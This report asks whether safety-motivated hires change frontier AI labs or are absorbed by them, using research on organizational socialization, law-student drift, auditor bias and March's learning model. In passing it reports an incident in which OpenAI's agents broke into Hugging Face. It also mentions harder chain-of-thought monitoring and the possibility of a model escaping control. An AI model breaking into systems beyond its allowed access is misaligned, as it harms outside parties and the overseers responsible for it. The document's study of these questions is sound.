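# Do safety-motivated hires change frontier AI labs, or do the labs absorb them?

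## What would count as changing a lab, and what as being absorbed?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and each employs people to make its models safe. Some of them took the job because they think advanced AI could do enormous harm, even cause human extinction, and they hoped to reduce that risk from inside. A safety-motivated hire is anyone who joins a lab mainly for that reason, whatever team they join.

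People who share these fears disagree about whether such hires make the labs more careful or end up helping them do what they would have done anyway. They disagree partly because they interpret the question differently. Both sides can be right when one points to researchers who are still as worried as when they joined and the other points to labs that keep releasing stronger models.

### What safety staff do and why they join

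Alignment researchers try to make models do what their developers intend. Other staff test models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, usually before a release. ("Capabilities" are what AI models can do, and capabilities work aims to make them able to do more.) Policy staff write the lab's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Staff also write the safety reports that accompany new models.

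Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni describe these jobs more concretely in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of October 2026, written the week after OpenAI fired them. Korbak studied whether people can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, and why this had become harder with OpenAI's newer models. Wang co-led a programme on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour and worked with other companies on commitments to keep models open to monitoring. Korbak and Balesni also helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of this work produces findings and arguments, and somebody else usually decides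 what to do about them.

The main attraction of working inside a lab is access. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay for people considering such a job, says there are far fewer steps between research and a deployed system inside a lab, because a manager there is responsible for persuading the relevant people that the research matters, though it warns that this does not always work. The essay also mentions able and experienced colleagues, who speed up both the work and the learning. Newcomers also learn the organization's norms, their role and its ways of thinking from those colleagues, a process called socialization. Whether these advantages justify taking the job is a separate dispute.

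### Safety in the founding of the labs

The founders of the three labs had much the same worry before they hired anyone. Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across all intellectual work. Legg has since led its technical safety team for AGI, according to a profile in TIME. After Google bought the company in 2014 for more than $600 million, Hassabis began setting up an ethics board inside Google (9to5Google, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*).

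OpenAI's founders feared AI and distrusted Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good if "someone other than Google" got there first (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). A month later Altman proposed a lab in which safety would be "a first-class requirement." Researchers' financial upside would not depend on what they built, which he thought would remove some of the conflict of interest. Musk agreed to all of it (Internal Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*). By November Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. OpenAI (2024) published that email during its legal fight with Musk.

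Rivalry was part of this from the start. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", one of several such remarks in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. A *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book on Hassabis and DeepMind, quotes a passage about a meeting of DeepMind's safety board. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended and heard the company's plans. In Hassabis's view, they then used what they had heard to double-cross him by helping to start OpenAI. If he is right, a board DeepMind set up for safety helped to produce a competitor.

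A group of OpenAI staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says they did so because they thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and they were not confident that it would go well.

Altman reasoned in 2015, as many people who take safety jobs do now, that someone would build advanced AI anyway, so careful people had better be involved. That motive is evidence of what OpenAI's founders believed and what rules they meant to adopt, but it doesn't show what they decided once models had become expensive. By OpenAI's own chronology, its leaders realized in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing, and in March 2019 they announced a capped-profit company inside the nonprofit.

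### Beliefs, work and decisions

When someone worried about AI joins a lab, three things can change, each without the others. The first is the hire's beliefs about how dangerous AI is and what the lab should do about it. Value drift is a change in a person's aims or beliefs toward those of the people around them. It isn't always a mistake, since those people are sometimes right. The second is the hire's work, meaning what they spend their days on and whose purposes it serves. The third is the lab's decisions about which models to train, when to release them, where to spend money and computing power, and what to lobby for.

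Evidence about one of these is easy to mistake for evidence about another. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. The report is good evidence that some people inside the labs are still afraid, but it doesn't show what they work on or whether any executive has acted on their fears. Researchers' fears also don't determine their effect on a lab, since someone who is afraid can spend a year making a product easier to sell, while someone who has come to think the fears are overblown may still run the test that stops a release.

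For this reason absorption, as a term, is about work. It is the state in which a hire's work serves the lab's existing priorities, whether or not the hire's beliefs have changed. To classify a case, start with the decisions. If the lab decided something differently because of the hire, and the difference reduced risk, the lab changed. If it did not, ask whether the work reduced risk in some other way. The hire may also leave at any point. That gives four outcomes, and for the first three an invented case is clearer than a real one:

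1. The lab changes. A tester shows that a new model would help an amateur make a pathogen, and the lab holds the release for two months to build safeguards it had not planned.
2. The hire does useful work but shifts no decision. A researcher publishes a way to detect deception that regulators and other labs take up, while her own lab trains and releases on the schedule it already had.
3. The lab absorbs the hire. An engineer who came to study loss of control spends three years making a chatbot follow instructions more smoothly, because the product team needs it.
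4. The hire leaves. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, as Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, recounts.

The economist Albert Hirschman called the two responses to a failing organization voice (objecting from within) and exit (leaving). One person's exit can prompt other people's voice, as when several of Coxon's colleagues stayed at Anthropic and endorsed his concerns. A resignation can therefore, in principle, change a lab more than another year of employment would have. Useful work and absorption also overlap. A method that makes a model easier to control often makes it a better product, and the gain in capabilities or commercial value from safety research is called capabilities spillover.

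### Why the evidence is hard to read

People who have left a lab speak more freely than people who are still there. Korbak and colleagues wrote their letter as former employees, and their main complaint was that the firings had made the remaining staff afraid to speak. Curi describes a small group of current researchers who openly criticize company strategy on social media, but these researchers are so scarce that the most sought-after have had pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders therefore hear a good deal from former employees and from researchers who are nearly irreplaceable, and much less from ordinary testers.

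Any successes tend to be confidential. Balesni worked on joint commitments in discussion with board members and senior executives, where outsiders would not see a success. A release delayed by a month because a tester objected looks like any other release from outside. Readers who assume there are no hidden successes will mistake secrecy for failure, but if they allow for any number of them, they can never conclude that a lab has absorbed its hires.

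A safety hire's effect on a lab is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the person not been hired. The hardest problem in measuring it is that nobody can observe the lab without its safety staff. OpenAI's position on regulation illustrates this. The company had resisted regulation, but by October 2026 it was working more closely with lawmakers in several states and had backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an independent auditing bill in California. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped push the company there. An OpenAI spokesperson said that what the company sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy positions. People close to the companies gave a third explanation, that executives adapted to political backlash and safety incidents and, expecting some regulation whatever they did, set out to shape it.

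These explanations are compatible. OpenAI learns about its own technology partly from its safety staff, who run the tests and investigate the incidents. An OpenAI investor also told Curi that chief executives must embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. If so, staff can influence a company without saying anything, because the company doesn't want to lose them. But this influence belongs to people whose skills the lab needs to build models, so a policy analyst with the same opinions may have none.

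Whether a smaller episode counts as changing a lab depends on whether an executive's personal donation counts as a lab decision. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give a second $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes regulation it regards as excessive. The group had already received the first $25 million. Brockman told staff that the matter had become "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to report on the politics behind the reversal, and its title credits employees. OpenAI says the gifts were personal and not the company's, according to 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, a Chinese-language account of a Reuters report. Employees therefore probably did change an executive's mind about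 his own money. That is some evidence of their influence, but weaker evidence about what the lab itself will train, release or lobby for.

Almost everyone who describes these events has an interest in them. A lab looks better to recruits and regulators if it appears to listen to its safety staff, while a critic who wants people to refuse such jobs has reason to say that the staff have no real influence. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives two incompatible accounts of the three dismissals. The former employees said that the company had punished them for speaking out on safety or for working with outside researchers, and the company said that they had mishandled sensitive information. Even an honest hire may misjudge their own influence. A comment on *Selling out to AI companies is bad*, a post on a forum where many people debate these careers,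 suggests that people overestimate their influence on others and underestimate others' influence on them. The commenter offers this as a hypothesis, but it is a good reason to look for evidence beyond a hire's own account.

### Which observations favour which answer

Safety-motivated hires are most likely to get false credit for a change when outside pressure caused it. In December 2026 the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, with January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, lists Nvidia and SpaceX among the six. When companies this different take the same step by the same date, the staff of any one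 of them are unlikely to be the whole cause. But Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators employee-like access on 12 September, more than two weeks before the companies signed their accord with the president. Staff may have influenced that promise, and so may the Hugging Face break-in.

Adding an auditor or safety team can also be symbolic compliance, the creation of offices and policies that signal good conduct without changing core decisions. The useful test is whether the lab then does anything expensive differently. For each outcome, the table applies that test along with timing and comparison between labs.

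| Outcome | Observations that favour it | Observations that prove little |
|---|---|---|
| The lab changes | Staff objected first, and the lab then delayed, limited or paid for something at a cost to itself; people with opposed interests agree on why; rivals under the same outside pressure did not follow | A new team, title or policy; a hire's own account of having influence |
| The hire does useful work but shifts no decision | Outsiders use the research or tests to reduce risk; the lab's schedule, spending and lobbying stay as they were | A long list of publications |
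| The lab absorbs the hire | Projects follow product needs; results that help sales go into use while results that would slow a release do not; safety staff move to capabilities work | A change of opinion alone; high pay alone |
| The hire leaves | The person departs, with dated reasons that others can check; what the lab does next shows whether leaving had any effect | The number of departures, without the number who stayed or joined |

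## How do organizations change the people who join them?

### Selection without persuasion

The staff of a lab could become less worried about AI over the years even if nobody who worked there changed their mind. People apply to organizations they think will suit them, organizations hire the applicants who seem to fit, and employees who turn out not to fit leave. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider described this attraction-selection-attrition cycle in 1987 and argued that it makes an organization's staff more and more alike. The cycle also gives founders and senior managers a lasting influence, since later applicants respond to the kind of place they built.

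Staff turnover can easily look like value drift. In a hypothetical lab with 100 safety staff, 50 are very alarmed about AI and 50 are moderately worried. Over three years, 20 of the alarmed staff resign and are replaced by moderately worried people. The alarmed share falls from 50% to 30%, so surveys before and after would show a steep drop in concern, even though nobody changed their mind. To distinguish turnover from value drift, a researcher has to follow the same people over time, including those who leave.

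The cycle is well known, but the evidence for it is less firm. Bretz, Ash and Dreher, in *Do People Make the Place?*, tested the attraction step by giving each subject job offers from two organizations and asking them to accept one. If people seek out organizations that match their needs, those who accepted one offer should have had different needs from those who accepted the other. The two groups differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured, and the researchers concluded that support for the idea was weak. The test does not show whether hiring and quitting sort people more than applying does.

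### Socialization

Selection needs no effort to change anyone. Socialization often involves a good deal, and Van Maanen and Schein (1977), in *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, tried to predict what it does to people. Their paper, published in final form in 1979, describes an organization's treatment of newcomers as a choice within each of six pairs of tactics:

- Collective or individual: newcomers go through training as a group, or each goes through it alone.
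- Formal or informal: they learn apart from the regular staff, or they learn on the job.
- Sequential or random: they pass through known steps in a set order, or the steps are unclear.
- Fixed or variable: they know when each step will end, or they have to wait and see.
- Serial or disjunctive: someone who has done the job trains them, or they have no predecessor to copy.
- Investiture or divestiture: the organization affirms who they already are, or it tries to strip that away and rebuild them.

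A newcomer might do the job as predecessors did, find new ways of doing it, or redefine its purpose. Van Maanen and Schein expected newcomers to preserve the role when the organization's socialization tactics were sequential, variable, serial and divesting. Someone who learns each step from a predecessor and doesn't know when the next promotion will come has good reason to copy that predecessor. Van Maanen and Schein expected newcomers to redefine the role when the tactics were individual, informal, random, disjunctive and investing.

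Gareth Jones tested Van Maanen and Schein's theory in 1986 on MBA graduates in new jobs. He grouped the tactics into an "institutionalized" set (collective, formal, sequential, fixed, serial and investing) and an "individualized" set of their opposites. Graduates who had been through the institutionalized tactics tended to keep their roles as they were, and the others tended to change them. The tendency to keep roles unchanged was stronger among graduates with little confidence in their abilities. Jones disagreed with Van Maanen and Schein about investiture. They thought that affirming newcomers frees them to change the job, whereas he thought that a warm welcome makes people more willing to accept the job as it is.

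Ashforth and Saks (1996), in *Socialization tactics*, surveyed business graduates four months and ten months into new jobs. Institutionalized tactics were associated with fewer attempts to change the role and less actual change, but also with less stress, less confusion about the job, more commitment to the organization and a weaker intention to quit. Newcomers therefore have some reason to welcome the treatment that makes them conform. However, the graduates supplied all the data themselves, and contented employees may describe both their training and their job generously. The study also measured what people did with a role and how attached they felt, rather than what they believed. QIC-WD's *Organizational Socialization*, a summary of this research, lists newcomers' own traits and habits as influences too, such as a proactive personality and a readiness to seek information. In James March's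 model of mutual learning, the organization also learns from newcomers who haven't yet taken on its beliefs.

### Accountants, doctors and lawyers

A newcomer may act like everyone else because they have come to share the organization's values, or because they have learned what it expects of them. *Two-Sided Cultural Fit* (2023) treats these as separate kinds of fit with different consequences, and links shared values to a person's attachment to the group. The distinction matters for studying drift because people no longer have to meet the organization's expectations once they leave, but they may keep the values they adopted there.

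In *Matching People and Organizations*, Chatman (1991) followed 171 entry-level auditors in eight of the largest US accounting firms for about two years. She compared how each recruit ranked a set of value statements with how the firm's experienced members ranked them, and used the correlation as the measure of fit. Recruits whose values matched the firm's when they arrived adjusted faster, were more satisfied, and stayed longer. These results reflect selection, including the attrition that Bretz, Ash and Dreher didn't test. Recruits who went through the most vigorous socialization also ended up closer to the firm's values than the rest, which is evidence that their stated values changed. Chatman measured recruits only while they worked for the firms, so the study can't show whether their values moved back after they left.

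Howard Becker and Blanche Geer reached a more hopeful conclusion in 1958, after observing University of Kansas medical students at different stages of the four-year course. The students arrived wanting to help people. They soon found that there was more to learn than anyone could learn, and began to study whatever they thought the faculty would examine. On the wards they tended to see patients as medical problems to learn from. To an outsider this looked like cynicism. As graduation approached and the pressure eased, the students talked about their ideals again, now with a better idea of what medical practice involved. On this reading, their cynicism was a temporary adaptation to medical school.

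Becker and Geer worked from field notes at one school, so they did not measure how far idealism fell or how much of it returned. Their evidence that it returned came from what students said before they had practised as doctors. *The Sociology of Medical Education*, a review of the research of that period, described the field's patterns and disputes as buried in a mass of separate reports. A much later survey, *Decline of medical student idealism in the first and second year* (Morley, Roseamelia and colleagues, 2013), found that idealism was already falling in the two years before students reached the wards. It covered only those two years, so it cannot test whether idealism recovers by the end of medical school.

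Research on lawyers is more relevant to people who join an AI lab to do good. Surveys since the 1970s have found that many students enter law school hoping to work in the public interest, for example in legal aid or as public defenders, but then take jobs at private firms. Researchers call this public interest drift, and Newman (2023) treats it as a current problem. *From Idealists to Hired Guns?* (Bliss, 2018) collects the earlier figures. The Wisconsin result comes from *Law Student Idealism and Job Choice*, a 1996 follow-up of the class of 1976.

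| Law school | On entry | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 70% expressed a preference for public-interest careers | 2% planned to take such jobs in their third year |
| Denver | 33% planned public-interest careers | About 17% planned them in their third year |
| Wisconsin | Over half had some interest in public-interest law | 13% started in legal aid, public defence or a nonprofit |

The Harvard and Wisconsin figures probably exaggerate the change, because they compare a loose expression of interest with a narrow category of job. The Denver survey compared earlier plans with later ones, and the share fell by half.

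Critics of law schools blamed students' loss of idealism on the first year of teaching, which trains them to argue for any client and set aside their moral reactions to a case. Sceptics replied that there was little idealism to lose, since new students give survey answers that sound good. Students often blame their debts, but studies have repeatedly failed to find a strong link between the size of a student's debt and the choice of job. The gap in pay between firms and public-interest employers seems to matter somewhat more. In an experiment at New York University, students were more likely to pursue public-interest jobs if the school waived their tuition at the start than if it promised to forgive their loans after ten years of such work. Students' feelings about debt therefore seem to have had a separate effect on their choices.

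Bliss followed 66 students from three entering classes at one elite law school between 2008 and 2014, conducting 153 interviews. Eighteen students initially preferred public-interest work but had accepted internships at large firms by their second year, while 19 kept to the public-interest path. Nobody moved in the opposite direction. The sample is too small to establish how common drift is, but the repeated interviews show when it happened, which the surveys could not.

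The first year of classes changed these students' preferences very little. They arrived with sincere but vague hopes, and at the end of the year their hopes were still vague and they still disapproved of corporate law. They then faced a deadline, because large firms recruited at the end of the first summer. Public-interest employers hired in the third year or later and often required new lawyers to win their own funding through a fellowship. Most of the students who drifted said they applied to firms as a precaution, and some hoped to split the summer between a firm and a nonprofit. Nearly all of them accepted the firms' offers.

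The law students began to describe themselves differently during job interviews. Those with a record of campaigning had to tell one interviewer after another why a corporate firm appealed to them, without showing any doubt. One student, who had claimed an interest in litigation because it sounded right, told Bliss, "because I was saying it so much I started to believe it." Students also changed their opinions of the lawyers, whom they had expected to be "evil" and found to be "chill" and "down to earth". Some of this change corrected a crude stereotype, but several students worried that the interviewers had charmed them without telling them much about the work.

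By the following spring, many of the students still disapproved of large firms and now called themselves sellouts. They cared less about being lawyers and described the job as a temporary way to pay off debt or get training. Bliss found that the students had adapted to the hiring system and partly changed their attitudes. In the terms this report uses for AI labs, they were on their way to being absorbed, with only modest value drift.

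The evidence on whether they went back is mixed. Three of the 18 turned to public-interest work after firms postponed or withdrew their offers during the recession. In a national study of legal careers, 7.2% of the lawyers who were in the very largest firms two or three years after law school were in public-interest practice in their twelfth year, and 0.2% were in legal services or public defence. Many of those lawyers had never wanted such work, so the figures understate the share of idealists who returned. Still, they give little reason to expect that most people who plan to leave after a few years will.

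### How taking a side alters belief

The student who began to believe in litigation is an example of a well-studied effect. People who act against their beliefs feel an inconsistency, and it is often easier to change the belief than to take back the act. People who are unsure what they think may also infer it from their own behaviour, as an observer would. Interviews can't isolate these effects because people have usually chosen the side they take in ordinary life, but experimenters can assign people a side.

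Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors at one of the Big Four US firms. The auditors had five years' experience on average, and nine later withdrew their answers. Half were asked to imagine that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second 21%. The two groups' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. The auditors had no real client, and they had reason to be careful because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent forms were titled "Auditor independence and bias".

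The next experiment tested whether people can put such a role aside when they are paid to. Moore and his co-authors put 112 people into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, to negotiate the sale of a fictitious company. Each agent advised their client openly and then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. The experimenters told agents to be as impartial as they could and paid a bonus for coming within $3 million of the $14 million that eight professors of accounting and finance had settled on. Sellers' agents still put the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents put it at $9.8 million.

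The agents knew their roles had affected them but greatly underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought the role had raised their estimates by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together, these amounts account for about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap. The agents also did little to restrain their clients. Among agents who suggested changes to a client's valuation, more than half recommended a more extreme one, regardless of how the experimenters paid them.

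The agents' private estimates did not differ significantly by whether they received a fixed fee, earned more when their client got a better price, or depended on the client for further business. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received a fixed fee, but some never met their clients while others spent a few minutes getting to know them. This made no significant difference either. The private estimates again diverged, at $16.5 million for sellers' agents and $11.3 million for buyers' agents, so representing one side was enough to bias them. However, with only about 19 agents in each condition, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect of money or friendship, and the sums were tiny compared with a professional's income.

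Moore and colleagues acknowledge that agents may instead have given biased private estimates to be consistent with their recent public advice. The agents also faced no punishment for getting it wrong, though a real auditor might. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), called the wider process "moral seduction" and argued that professionals often don't realize how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. If that is right, penalties for deliberate dishonesty will miss much of the problem.

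*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) tested whether arguing an assigned side changes the beliefs of experienced debaters, who might be expected to resist. The study covered four international debating tournaments, two in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. The tournaments assign debaters at random to argue for or against a motion and give them 15 minutes to prepare. Because the assignment is random, any average difference in belief between the two sides must come from it. The study had 473 debaters from 58 countries answer questions on 19 motions. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, for example, debaters judged how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen area of passport-free travel.

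The two sides disagreed about the facts before anyone had made a speech. On average, debaters arguing for a motion gave the facts that favoured it a probability about 7 percentage points higher than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that the teams arguing for the motion in other rooms would win. They were asked about other rooms so that pride in their own ability would not affect their answers. Before the debate, debaters also divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, and there was no clear difference between the two sides.

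After debaters heard the other side's arguments for an hour, the gap in factual beliefs between the two sides narrowed to about 5 points, but the gap in confidence widened to about 8, and a modest difference appeared in their donations. Raising the prize for accurate answers from €5 to €50 didn't remove the effect. More experienced and successful debaters shifted less in their factual beliefs, but no less in their confidence that their side had the better case. Debaters seem to persuade themselves partly because they prepare by thinking of arguments for their own side and then don't correct for having done so. Self-persuasion may also help them perform, since debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their assigned side received higher scores.

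These effects are small. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate them at about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation for factual beliefs and for confidence. They appeared within 15 minutes, and nobody checked whether they lasted until the following week. An employee may argue the same side for years, and over that time the effect could build up or level off. None of these experiments ran long enough to find out.

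### What carries over to safety researchers

The selection argument applies to AI labs almost unchanged. People who think no decent person should work at a frontier lab don't apply, and those who become convinced of it after joining are likely to leave. If the remaining safety staff seem calmer than safety researchers elsewhere, selection alone could explain the difference.

The experiments on taking sides apply to some safety jobs more than others. An employee who writes the argument that a model is safe enough to release is in much the same position as the debater, and will probably come to overestimate the argument's strength somewhat. A colleague assigned to break the model's safeguards has the opposite role, and may come to think the model more dangerous than it is. An assigned role can therefore push beliefs away from the lab's commercial interests as well as towards them. Both employees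 still work for the company whose product they are judging, as the auditors in the first experiment imagined they did, and both have pay and often equity at stake.

The effects of socialization are harder to predict. Many safety jobs are new, with no predecessor to copy, and labs hire people for expertise they already have. Van Maanen and Schein would expect both conditions to lead hires to reshape their jobs. Jones would agree about the missing predecessor but would expect hires who are valued for their existing expertise to conform. As safety teams grow and settle into routines, more newcomers will learn the job from someone who has done it before, and both theories predict that these newcomers will change it less.

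Safety researchers also differ from the people in these studies. Bliss's students knew little about legal careers, and the debaters had to guess at statistics that few of them could have known. Many safety researchers arrive with a detailed view of the dangers of AI, and some have defended it in public for years, so they have less reason to infer their opinions from the job they have just taken. They may not need to disguise their motives in interviews either, because the labs' founders professed the same worry. But researchers who have spent years arguing that AI is dangerous have also been persuading themselves, so their views weren't neutral to begin with. The practised debaters showed that experience only partly protects people from this self-persuasion.

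The outside community may be the most important difference. Many safety researchers have friends and collaborators in universities, nonprofits and rival labs who share their fears and read their work. Similar ties seem to have helped law students. In the Wisconsin class, political orientation and taking part in a social action law programme best predicted who took a public-interest or similar job. Students with stronger commitments were probably more likely to join the programme, so the figures don't show how much the programme itself influenced them. Bliss still judged such circles to be perhaps the most effective support for a public-interest career.

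His interviews also show how these circles can fail. First-year students who wanted public-interest careers formed tight groups in which everyone claimed to be completely certain, so a student with doubts had nobody to discuss them with before the firms began recruiting. In several groups, about half the members took jobs at firms. The friendships mostly survived because the others relaxed their standards. One student who had called such people sellouts in her first year said in her second that she couldn't judge their situation. If enough members of a safety community go to work for the labs, the rest may find it just as awkward to tell those friends that they have changed.

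## When do newcomers change the organization instead?

### March's model of mutual learning

The studies of law students and auditors measured what happened to the newcomers and treated the organization as fixed. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), James March, an organization theorist at Stanford, used a computer simulation in which both the newcomers and the organization could change. He wanted to find out when an organization's accepted beliefs improve through contact with its members. He called these beliefs the organizational code, which is found in procedures, norms and rules as well as in what people say. At a frontier lab, the code might include the view that a certain set of tests is enough before a release.

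Reality in the simulation consists of 30 independent facts, each of which is 1 or −1 at random. Fifty people each have a belief about every fact, which can be 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. Their beliefs are random at the start, so on average they know nothing. The code has a position on each fact too, and begins at 0 on all of them. Two things then happen in every period:

1. People learn from the code. Wherever the code has a position and a person's belief differs from it, the person switches to the code's position with probability p1. A high p1 means fast socialization.
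2. The code learns from some of the people. Only those who are right about more of the 30 facts than the code count, and March calls them the superior group. If most of them disagree with the code about a fact, the code switches to their view with probability 1 − (1 − p2)^k. Here p2 is the code's rate of learning, and k is the number in the group who disagree with the code minus the number who agree.

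Nobody in the model checks beliefs against reality, and people influence each other only through the code, so false beliefs can spread just as true ones do. The superior group's mistakes enter the code along with its knowledge, and everyone else then learns both from the code. Eventually all fifty people hold the same beliefs as the code, and nothing changes after that, even where a shared belief is wrong.

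### A worked example

Suppose a newcomer thinks that a lab's tests miss a serious danger, the code contains the opposite belief, and the newcomer is the only person in the superior group. Then k is 1, and with p2 at 0.1, the code switches with probability 0.10 in each period. If the group instead has five people who all disagree with the code, the probability is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 0.41.

Because k is a net figure, it falls by two when an ally adopts the code's view and stays in the group. If one of the five does this, four people disagree and one agrees, so k drops to 3 and the probability to 0.27. If a second person follows, k is 1 and the probability is back to 0.10, the same as for a newcomer with no allies.

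How long the newcomer keeps disagreeing with the code depends on p1. With p1 at 0.5, the probability that they still disagree after three periods is 0.5^3, or 0.125. With p1 at 0.1, it is 0.9^3, or about 0.73. If nothing else changes, the chance that the code switches no later than the newcomer does is p2 / (1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)). This is about 18% for the quickly socialized newcomer (p1 = 0.5) and 53% for the slowly socialized one (p1 = 0.1), although both are equally right.

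### Slow learners and new arrivals

March ran each version of the simulation 80 times. Slower socialization left the organization with more accurate beliefs in the end, and the best results by far came when the code learned quickly from people who learned slowly. The code can improve only by learning from people whose beliefs differ from it, and fast socialization leaves too few of them.

Slow learners do worse individually because the code is more accurate than the average member, so people who adopt it quickly are right more often in the early periods. When March mixed fast and slow learners, the slow ones contributed a disproportionate share of the improvement, but the fast ones got a disproportionate share of the benefit. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The myopia of learning*, add that people get ahead by learning the code as fast as they can, even though the organization would learn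 more if they took longer. A safety hire who won't give way on a disputed point may be helping the lab while hurting their own career.

New arrivals are another source of disagreement. March had people leave at random and replaced them with newcomers whose beliefs were random. The newcomers knew less, on average, than the people they replaced, but when socialization was fast, moderate turnover still improved the code, because a few newcomers were right where the code was wrong. When socialization was slow, turnover made the code worse.

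Turnover mattered most when reality kept changing. In one version of the model, each fact had a 2% chance of reversing in each period. Without turnover, the code improved for a while and then decayed until it was no better than chance. When each person had a 10% chance of being replaced in each period, the code stayed moderately accurate. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* (Rodan, 2005) extended the model and found that the best level of turnover raised knowledge by an average of 8% in a stable world and 42% in a changing one. With enough turnover, fast socialization even became an advantage.

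Even at a fast-growing lab with plenty of newcomers, turnover probably brings in less disagreement than it does in March's simulation. March's recruits have random beliefs, and he warned that turnover would help much less if the organization chose recruits who already resembled the code. The attraction-selection-attrition cycle predicts that organizations will do exactly that. People also leave at random in the simulation, but Levinthal and March, drawing on Hirschman, point out that when dissatisfied people leave an organization, less demanding people remain.

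The result about slow socialization also depends on how much people know at the start. In March's simulation, a third of people's initial beliefs are right, a third are wrong and a third are blank. Chanda, Ray and McKelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, rebuilt the model from his published description and varied those proportions. Slow socialization still produced the better code with March's proportions, but fast socialization did when members started with a larger share of wrong beliefs. If safety hires were more often wrong than right about AI, a lab would do well to socialize them quickly. Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, also found that March's paper doesn't fully match the program that produced his results, so his exact numbers are less reliable than the general pattern.

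### Who counts as right

March could identify the superior group because he had the list of 30 facts and could check everyone's beliefs against it. A real organization has no such list, so it must decide whom to learn from in some other way.

Rodan tested seniority as a criterion by letting the code learn from people who had served longer than average. In a stable world, relying partly on seniority did little harm, because long-serving members had absorbed a fairly accurate code. When seniority was the only criterion, the organization couldn't learn at all. In a changing world, learning fell steadily as reliance on seniority grew.

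Hierarchy causes similar problems. In *Extending March's Exploration and Exploitation*, Bray and Prietula (2007) replaced the single code with a hierarchy of two to five tiers, in which managers learn from their best-informed direct reports and the reports learn from their managers. When beliefs passed mostly downwards and nobody left, the average person's beliefs became less accurate than under the alternatives, and the loss was greater in organizations with more tiers.

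Labs can check the answers to some disputes about safety. Testers can find out within days or weeks whether a model can break into a practice network, and someone who keeps predicting such results correctly builds a track record. Nobody can yet check whether a much more capable model would escape its developers' control, and if one did, they might find out too late for the knowledge to help.

A long period without an accident can also mislead people. Levinthal and March give the example of nuclear safety, where most workers will never see a major disaster and so are likely to overestimate their ability to prevent one. Organizations also tend to promote people who have succeeded, and success leads people to underestimate the risks they took. The executives who decide on a release may therefore be the people whose experience has misled them most.

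A lab might instead trust whoever has been right about questions that are already settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) offers a test of that approach. In 2022 the institute asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) to forecast developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, along with the risk of human extinction. Their accuracy on the 38 questions settled so far, out of 172, had almost no correlation with their views on the long-term risks.

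Many of the settled questions, such as those about the price of hydrogen, had nothing to do with AI. The experts did better than the superforecasters on four questions about AI benchmarks and a mathematics competition, giving the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, against 9.7% for the superforecasters. Neither group expected AI to progress as fast as it did. The results are not evidence that worried people are wrong, but they are of little use to a lab deciding whose worries to act on.

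A lab will probably judge people by what it can measure, so those who have been right about training runs and products gain standing. March's model suggests a risk that the lab will also adopt their opinions about catastrophe, where they have no track record. In the model, a newcomer who is right about catastrophe but knows less overall than the organizational code has no influence. A safety researcher who is also an outstanding engineer should have much more.

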